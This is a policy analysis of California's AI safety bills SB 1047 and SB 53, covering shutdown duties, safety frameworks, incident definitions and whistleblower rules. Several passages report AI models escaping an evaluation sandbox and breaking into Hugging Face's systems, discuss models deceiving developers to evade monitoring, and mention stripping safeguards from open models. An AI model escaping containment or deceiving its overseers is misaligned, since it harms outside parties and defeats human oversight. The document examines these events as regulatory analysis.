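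Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI developers, made a stronger argument in a letter to Wiener. The firm accepted that perjury requires knowledge, but pointed out that officers would have to swear to judgments about uncertain risks. It argued that their lawyers would advise them to list every danger they could think of, making the certifications less informative. This could have happened even if no prosecutor ever brought a case. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which, above a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

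The August amendments replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General, subject to existing law on false documents. This addressed the fear of prison, but a company could still be liable for a false statement, so its lawyers would have had some reason to recommend a long list. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference.

### Full shutdown

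The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model in an emergency. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version required a "kill switch" that could stop the model and all its copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices". Open-source developers had good reason to worry, because a developer that had published its model's weights could not have stopped every copy.

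The 5 June version limited the duty to machines that the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster controlled. The Chamber of Commerce called its exception for certain licenses unnecessarily difficult to interpret. Later that month, the Assembly committee simplified the definition so that developers would have to be able to stop "a covered model", its training, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

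However, "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so "a covered model", read literally, could still include one that strangers had downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, then argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings considers her claim harder to classify than the other misrepresentations it discusses. The bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives, which suggested that downloaded copies were exempt, but the unqualified "a covered model" suggested that they were not. The 5 June version did not have this ambiguity, which the committee introduced by simplifying the definition.

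The final text limited the shutdown duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer" and required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers could now meet the duty, but no wording could have made it protect people from a dangerous model that was already outside the developer's control.

### Uniform prices

Early versions of the bill required developers selling access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule. Wiener wanted start-ups to have the same opportunities as larger companies. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models while also owning businesses that used them. The group said these companies could therefore offer favored customers better prices than those customers'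 competitors received.

Anthropic asked legislators to delete the rule, saying it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended consequences for the AI and cloud markets. The drafters removed it in August after similar feedback from start-ups and larger companies, according to Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill. Neither Anthropic nor Calvin described the consequences in detail, but the text suggests one. An exception let cluster operators give discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers, but it did not mention start-ups. On a strict reading, a cloud company could not have offered a new AI business free computing credits, even though the rule was meant to help such businesses.

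Deleting the rule did not reduce the bill's protection against catastrophe, but it weakened Wiener's second aim of helping smaller companies. That aim now depended mainly on CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Under the final text, the CalCompute provisions would take effect only if the legislature funded them in a budget.

### Harm from public information

A developer should not be responsible for a disaster merely because its model repeated something from an encyclopedia. Early versions of the bill tried to express this by covering only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, the bill might not cover the attack, because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

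Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the June amendment excluded harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". Staff admitted that this wording was imperfect because it gave AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from most liability for what users post. It also did not address online information that had originally come from another advanced AI.

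The August version narrowed the exclusion to information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find in public sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. Each paper might be public, but an ordinary person could not assemble them, so the resulting attack would count as a critical harm.

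This was probably the most successful of the August changes, since it brought the text closer to its stated purpose and closed a gap. But the text still ruled out only covered models as alternative sources. If a free model below the compute threshold could give an ordinary person the same instructions, the developer of a covered model could have argued that the information was already public. The exclusion would have covered more information as smaller models improved.

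The drafters left a vague catch-all in the definition of "critical harm," which still included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Anthropic had asked them to remove it. The catch-all could have helped the law cover unforeseen dangers, but it gave developers little idea of what to test for.

### Open weights and other people's misuse

The best argument that SB 1047 would restrict open models was based on its rules for releasing and testing models, not on the kill switch. The final text barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The safety protocol also had to explain how tests assessed the risk of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from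 leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that published weights therefore could not rely on having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

The bill would not have stopped a company from publishing a model that lacked dangerous abilities. But if a model could provide serious help with a biological weapon, its developer would have struggled to show that publishing the weights was reasonable. An industry coalition wrote in a letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024) that the bill's liability rules would foreclose "open-sourcing large models". That claim was too broad, because a model's size alone would not have prevented its release, but it was probably right about sufficiently dangerous models.

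Restricting open models would have been consistent with the bill's purpose. People who object to the restriction disagree with legislators about whether the benefits of open models outweigh the danger, and better drafting cannot resolve that disagreement.

The coalition also complained that the bill held developers liable instead of punishing the people who caused harm. In its July letter, Anthropic defended shared responsibility by arguing that a laptop manufacturer cannot prevent a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. This argument supports a duty on companies that keep their models on their own servers. It is weaker for open weights, because a user can undo the training and the developer's most effective precaution may be not to publish the weights.

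The two sides disagreed about how much of this liability was new. Brookings argued that negligence law already required reasonable care from AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz had told Wiener in its August letter that software companies usually limit their liability through contracts, and that courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. But people killed in an attack would have no contract with the developer, and their deaths would not be purely economic losses. The firm was right that the bill created new obligations, since negligence law does not require safety protocols or annual audits.

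Andreessen Horowitz also concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. The July text did not require a developer to do business in the state or deal with Californians, and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. New York's law leaves less doubt about its geographical reach because it refers to models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

Other parts of the letter were less reliable. The firm wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded a threshold in the bill, but that threshold applied only to companies that fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. It also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill placed its main duties on developers and defined "developer" to exclude small modifiers. The firm did, however, correctly warn that competitors might obtain confidential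 safety documents through public-records requests. The final text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from those requests.

### When the state could act

According to Brookings, the most significant amendment limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Under earlier versions, the Attorney General could seek large penalties from a company with an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic warned that the state might be mistaken about which precautions worked, and proposed letting companies write their own protocols. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

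The drafters adopted much of this proposal. In the final version, the state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. This reduced the danger that officials would punish sensible experiments, but Brookings judged that it significantly weakened the bill's protection. Penalties after a disaster also have a limited deterrent effect, because a company may be unable to pay for billions of dollars of damage.

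The Brookings article, written to correct misrepresentations of the bill, seems to have understated the state's remaining powers when it said that the Attorney General could now sue only if critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. Calvin's summary also treats penalties and injunctions separately, and explains that courts grant injunctions only for acts that threaten irreparable injury.

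### Responses to the August amendments

In July, Anthropic refused to support the bill. After the August amendments, it described the text as "halfway" between the original and its own proposal, and wrote that the benefits likely outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. It still disliked the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. It also worried that having to judge reasonable care might distract auditors from the most important safety questions.

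OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, according to ThePrint. Better drafting could have reduced the uncertainty, but it could not have resolved OpenAI's objection to state regulation. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

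Supporters of open-source AI were mostly unmoved by the amendments. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing". The industry coalition acknowledged changes on perjury and the timing of training but said most of its core concerns remained. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, praised "great improvements", especially the new public reporting requirements, but still saw problems with the bill's "underlying construct". They thought the bill was not based on enough evidence and would push developers toward closed models. They also argued that federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would work better.

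Academics had taken sides before the August amendments. On 7 August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) described the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Li and a group of Caltech researchers opposed it. These statements show that experts were divided, but not how the amendments affected academic opinion.

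### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would instead apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not mention perjury, shutdown, reasonable care or the definition of critical harm.

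Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* replied that the required safeguards mostly meant having, disclosing and following a policy. This understates the bill, which also required audits and a shutdown capability and prohibited some releases. But Newsom's description was misleading too, because the duties concerned catastrophic harm, not a chatbot's ordinary answers.

Newsom's complaint about harmless systems also stemmed partly from the June amendments. The limited duty exemption would have spared a large model if its developer could provide reasonable assurance that it lacked hazardous capabilities. The Assembly committee removed the exemption, which fixed a confusing duty but made the bill depend more heavily on size. An exemption that developers could claim after training and testing might have avoided the catch-22 and answered part of his objection.

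The wording of the bill's duties may not have been the main reason it failed. Newsom's message supports this view, as do the objections from OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo. The main counterexample is Anthropic, which accepted the bill's general aim and moved from refusing support to cautious approval because particular provisions were changed.

Another explanation is that the fixes came too late. Anthropic wrote that the bill drew so much opposition partly because its supporters underestimated collateral damage "until very late in the process". The perjury and pricing provisions were in the March version and stayed until August, about six weeks before the veto. By then, many opponents had publicly taken a position against the bill. Earlier amendments might have won more support, but they would not have satisfied people who opposed any state law or any compute threshold.

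Newsom later signed SB 53, which complicates both explanations. That law also identifies frontier models by training compute, and its requirements depend little on how people use the models, so his main stated objection to SB 1047 applies to it as well. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 most in what it requires developers to do, which suggests that the strength of SB 1047's duties mattered more to him than he indicated in his veto message, although by then he also had an expert report and another year of experience. The August amendments to SB 1047 changed how its duties would work but kept a general duty, enforceable by the state, to prevent catastrophe.

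### What SB 53 gave up

SB 53 kept the idea of a written safety protocol, now called a framework, but dropped or weakened most of the other duties.

| SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Protection given up |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | A rule under which the state could challenge a dangerous release |
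| Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | No equivalent | Assurance that the developer could stop a model in an emergency |
| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | No equivalent | An outside check on the developer's claims |
| Check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model | No equivalent | A record of who might be training one |
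| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Report most within 15 days | Up to 12 days of warning |

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, which would have let companies choose the contents of their own protocols, had the state focus on publication and honesty, and given developers 15 days to report incidents. The proposal would also have made a developer share liability if defects in its protocol contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 adopted the transparency but not this liability rule. In August 2024, Anthropic warned that, with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval.

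Victims can still sue for negligence and use a company's published framework as evidence, which partly makes up for the loss of the reasonable-care duty. But they can sue only after someone has been harmed, and SB 53 does not specify how much weight courts should give the framework. The shutdown duty is harder to replace. The final version of SB 1047 would have required developers only to be able to turn off models they controlled, and the drafters had already dealt with the main objection to this duty. Illinois has since restored the annual independent audit, starting in 2028, but not the shutdown duty.

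## Writing rules on safety frameworks, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 imposes no general duty to prevent catastrophe, so its protection depends on what people outside a company can learn about danger from the safety frameworks developers publish, the incidents they report and the warnings their employees give. The rules on these three refer to one another, so a gap in one can weaken the rest.

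### Frameworks that bind the companies that write them

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. They include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the statute sets no minimum standard for any of them. If the company breaks its framework, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

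Legislators chose this design knowingly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, called self-written protocols "fundamentally the basis of this bill", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). In a letter included in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors said they wanted companies to be open about their methods but did not want to prescribe technical standards. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, creating "a level playing field". Anthropic supported the bill for a similar reason, arguing in a letter published by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that without the law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

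A company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Vague promises also lower legal risk. Suppose two companies each run four safety tests before releasing a model, but the first had promised five tests and the second had promised "appropriate" testing. Only the first has broken the law, although both took the same care.

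The statute's good-faith defense adds to this incentive because it covers misleading statements about compliance but not violations of the framework itself. To use the defense, a company must have acted in good faith, and its statement must have been reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty for violating the framework depends on the violation's severity, but a lawyer advising the company would still prefer a framework worded so that the company can hardly violate it.

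The low maximum fine limits companies' incentive to weaken their safety commitments to avoid penalties, but some have weakened them anyway. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition could explain this equally well as fear of penalties. SB 53 allows such changes because a company can revise its framework whenever it likes.

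The statute does not specify which version of a company's framework is binding during the 30 days the company has to publish a material change. On a lenient reading, a company could loosen its framework, release a model under the new version and publish that version four weeks later. A court might instead hold the company to the version on its website, since that is the one the public could read.

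### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

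The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In a safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company wrote that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had that ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

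The choice between the two readings could decide the case. If high cybersecurity risk alone is enough, Altman's statement establishes that the safeguards were required, and the only remaining question is whether OpenAI had them. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, the answer depends on OpenAI's assessment of that ability. The company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

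Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, also rejected OpenAI's explanation, writing that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The vagueness of OpenAI's framework may be unintentional. The leading developers first published such documents as voluntary policies, when nobody expected a court to interpret them. But under SB 53, the ambiguity gives OpenAI a defense that clear wording might have taken away. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets a company adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed.

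### Making vague promises less attractive

One remedy is to require frameworks to state, at a minimum, what level of capability triggers extra safeguards for each kind of catastrophic risk in the statute, what those safeguards are, and who decides whether a model has reached that level. A rule like this would have made OpenAI specify in advance whether autonomy was part of the trigger.

The drawback would depend on how much detail the rule required. If a framework also had to name its tests, OpenAI would have had to commit to indirect measures of autonomy while it was still developing better ones. A more flexible rule would keep the trigger and the safeguards fixed but let companies replace a test if they published a reason.

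Requiring minimum content in safety frameworks would not stop a company from setting its trigger absurdly high. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants a quality standard, and points to the original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed unreasonable risks. The group would let federal agencies set standards based on the industry's best practices. A quality standard would address weak promises directly, but it would reopen the SB 1047 debate over what counts as reasonable.

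Legislators could also require courts to interpret an unclear safety framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with ambiguous insurance policies. Under that rule, OpenAI's admission of ambiguity would have strongly favored the Midas Project's reading. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but that requirement does not clearly extend to documents that companies write.

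Companies would probably respond by writing shorter frameworks and deleting anything ambitious, so the rule would work well only if the law also required minimum content. The rule could also punish honest mistakes. To reduce that risk, the law could let a company clarify its framework at any time, but apply a clarification that weakens a safeguard only to models released at least two weeks later. Changes that strengthen a framework could take effect immediately. OpenAI published its clarification together with GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would have had to install the safeguards or delay the release. The two-week wait would occasionally delay other releases too, and there would be some arguments over whether a change weakened a safeguard.

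Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and for enforcement to concentrate on material failures. These changes would make companies less afraid to make precise promises. The correction period makes sense for a missing document, but it would not work for a skipped safety test, because the public could have been using the model for two months before the company had to run the test.

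Legislators deliberately left minimum standards out of SB 53, but the lack of a rule for ambiguous promises looks more like an oversight. Although they spent a lot of effort deciding who should write the safety frameworks, they seem to have given little thought to who would settle disputes about what a framework meant.

### What developers must report, and when

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reports are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

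The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that a company might not know all the facts after 15 days. The statute mostly avoids this problem, because the report needs only the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can file an amended report later. As in New York and Illinois, the penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers that fail to report.

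The definition of an incident causes more trouble than the deadlines. The table compares each of the definition's four parts with an event from July 2026, when several OpenAI models left their closed test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools.

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face incident |
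|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | Not covered: no known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Probably not covered: the conduct fits, but the known damage was far below the catastrophic level |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Not covered: OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
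| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The incident falls outside the catastrophic-harm category only because its scale was too small. The statute's list of dangerous conduct includes both autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. OpenAI's critics could argue that a risk can materialize in part, so a small attack should count if the model was capable of a huge one, but a court would probably find that reading strained.

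Deception is the closest fit. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to escape its controls. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had not asked them to leave the test environment.

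A report would still have been due only if the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the person who put it there, just as burglary is different from fraud. Unless the models also misled OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems, the company had a good argument that it owed the state no report. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

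### Why the definition waits for someone to get hurt

The gap does not fit the purpose legislators recorded. One of SB 53's findings describes incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the system should identify potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. Yet three of the four incident categories apply only after harm has happened.

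The injury requirement was a compromise. The committee's analysis lists it among the concessions to opponents, describing a change that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Developers would previously have had to report stolen code even if nobody was hurt, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

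Lawmakers had also foreseen this kind of event. A framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight mechanisms, and an incident report must state whether internal use was involved. The deception category is narrower than the framework rule, because it covers circumvention of a developer's controls only when it is deceptive. Nothing in the committee's analysis explains this difference, so it was probably unintended.

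The compromise also seems to have accidentally weakened the 24-hour rule. That rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and most kinds of incident now require an injury or other harm. If someone stole a model's weights and was about to use them in an attack, this rule would not require the developer to warn anyone until the attack had hurt somebody. The committee's staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon, but the final text, read literally, does not cover that case until the weapon has caused harm.

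A limited amendment could close much of the gap. It could cover any case in which a frontier model, outside its developer's control, enters another party's computer system without permission. It could also apply the 24-hour rule to any event that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even if no one has been hurt yet.

Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident. KQED describes another case, in which a different OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Whether OpenAI would have had to report that case would depend on the model's permission to use the site. The state would receive more reports, some of them trivial, but each could be brief and confidential.

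Legislators would have to make the change themselves. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations deal with which models and developers the law covers, not how it defines an incident.

### The same incident under New York and EU law

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would almost certainly have covered an incident like this one. Its definition of a safety incident included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. Such an event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An AI system attacking another company on its own is a strong example of such evidence, although a developer could have disputed how much evidence a single break-in provides.

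The March 2026 amendment replaced that definition with one that closely follows California's. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so from January 2027 it will hear about incidents sooner than California does, but about fewer kinds than the original bill covered. This was also a compromise, made to keep the two states' rules consistent. The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, had lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53.

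The EU's AI Act raises a different problem, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an internal evaluation, including one that goes wrong. The argument is strongest for an unreleased model. But according to KQED, the models in the Hugging Face incident included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the exclusion would be a much weaker defense for that model's part in the attack.

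The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act uses to mean deliberate trials outside a laboratory. The incident may not fit that description, because OpenAI had meant to keep its models in a closed environment, even though Hugging Face's real systems were affected. Even if the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI would have to report the incident only if it counted as "serious". Serious harm to property qualifies, but a break-in that causes little lasting damage might not.

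The exclusion is probably an oversight caused by technological change. Its drafters wanted to leave laboratory research alone because a laboratory test of software rarely affects anyone outside. That reason no longer applies once a model under test enters another company's systems. One added sentence could end the exclusion at that point without burdening research that stays in the laboratory.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

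In August 2026, a month after the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor their new models during training and testing, in case a model hacked into a system or obtained private data. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

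The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not monitor its models may never have anything to report, even under a broader definition of an incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But monitoring alone would not be enough, because a developer that detected a similar break-in could still conclude that it had no duty to report it. California would need to change its rules on both monitoring and what counts as an incident.

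Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller developers would find such costs harder to bear, as OpenAI had argued in a letter to Newsom a year earlier.

The proposal's effect on smaller companies depends on who would have the new duties. If the duties applied only to large frontier developers, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, and the main burden would fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals. Kimura's concern would be more serious if legislators later extended the duties to every frontier developer. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

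### Which employees can report a danger

SB 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company who supervise the employee or can investigate the problem, but not reports to journalists.

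Other employees have narrower rights. California's general whistleblower law already bars employers from punishing anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can therefore report that a company hid a critical safety incident, misled the public about its framework or failed to follow it.

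The wording of the frameworks therefore matters to employees too. If a company promises five tests and runs four, an engineer who tells the Attorney General is reporting a violation. But if the company promised only "appropriate" testing, the same engineer may have nothing illegal to report, and might have no protection if they are not a covered employee.

Under the law, anyone can report a violation before it has hurt somebody. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the limits when it wrote that the law protects employees only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine who counts as a covered employee, but it does not restrict what those employees can report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, said employees would need a "crystal ball" to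 prove how much damage a risk would cause, but they need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

The threshold for reporting a lawful danger is still high. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however large, because that part covers only models acting without meaningful human oversight. By comparison, New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report significant harm to even one person. An engineer who is unsure whether a danger is large enough to qualify may say nothing.

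It is also unclear who is a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include much of a company's staff or only its catastrophic-risk team. The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorized access to weights that causes only property damage or loss, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. The chapter on incident reports has a separate definition that leaves out property damage. The drafters may have narrowed that definition and forgotten the other, which would help employees.

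An apparent oversight in SB 53 could also leave some whistleblowers unprotected. The law requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. But it bans retaliation only against those with reasonable cause for their belief, which is a stricter standard. LawAI notes that an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. Using the same standard in both places would fix this.

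### How late amendments narrowed the protection

Amendments narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections in the last days of the session. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version, describes protection for employees and contractors of large developers. By 5 September, amendments had removed contractors and protected only "covered employees" who reported dangers that broke no law. The Assembly committee's staff warned that outside auditors and red-teamers, who look for a model's flaws by attacking it, would have no protection.

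The final text was broader in some respects. It applied to all frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, and protected reports of any violation of the act, while the earlier version protected only reports of misleading statements about risk. Wiener told the Assembly committee that the whistleblower rules would cover smaller models that the rest of the bill did not, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

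The evidence suggests that contractors were removed as a compromise. The committee's staff listed this among the responses to the opposition. Adam Billen of Encode told the hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. His colleague Sunny Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had taken part in the negotiations.

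Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts the reports it covers from public-records requests. Officials can share them with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. A better argument for limiting who can report lawful dangers is that people who work on safety will make better-informed reports, an advantage that LawAI cites. This is a reason to include contractors, because developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

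The Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed any special rules for the industry. They argued that existing law was sufficient and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a standard, particularly in research, where experts may disagree about what is risky. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law from the other side, warning that its many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. Both complaints would be weaker if the statute listed the jobs it covered.

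Newsom's working group had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties as well as all employees. A narrower amendment could protect only contractors who test, audit or secure frontier models, and only when they report to the Attorney General. This would add little risk of publicity for companies, and the state could hear from outside testers, who are often well placed to notice when a developer skips a test it promised to run.

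## Updating the law after it passes

How long a drafting error lasts depends partly on who can correct it. SB 53 does not let any official change its definition of a critical safety incident, so the California legislature would have to pass another law to remove the injury requirement. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), and could at least clarify an unclear phrase.

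### Six ways to correct a text

Legislators can pass a new act or let an agency write binding rules. Officials can publish guidance on how they read the law, and judges can interpret it when somebody sues. A law can also include a scheduled review or an expiry date.

| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Accountability | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Months to years | High once in force | Recorded votes by elected members | High, especially in late negotiations |
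| Agency rules | Often about a year, faster in an emergency | High, unless a court finds that the agency exceeded its powers | Indirect, through elected officials and public comment | High, since companies have the most staff to spare for it |
| Official guidance | Weeks to months | Moderate, because courts can disagree | Weak | Moderate, and often out of public view |
| Court interpretation | Years | Low until a high court rules | Published reasons, but no voters to answer to | Low, though whoever can afford to sue picks the cases |
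| Scheduled review | Fixed date, but changes nothing by itself | None added | Published advice | Twice: during the review and again in the legislature |
| Expiry date | Fixed date | Falls as the date approaches | Forces a vote if the law is to continue | High, because opponents can win by delaying |

Nevada's motor vehicle department corrected the state's definition of a driverless car 15 months before the legislature did, because it already had the power to write rules. But an agency can choose not to use that power. Bullock favors federal rulemaking on frontier AI, but observes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. When officials have no suitable power, they may use an existing one beyond its original purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access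 to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The department acted quickly, but Anthropic had no due process, and other developers learned little about what would trigger another such order.

An expiry date helps opponents of a safety law, because they can end the law by blocking the vote to renew it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, is about to lapse unless Congress renews it, as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House, would do. A drafter could reduce this problem by letting only the compute threshold expire and naming a capability test to replace it.

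### From regulations to recommendations in California

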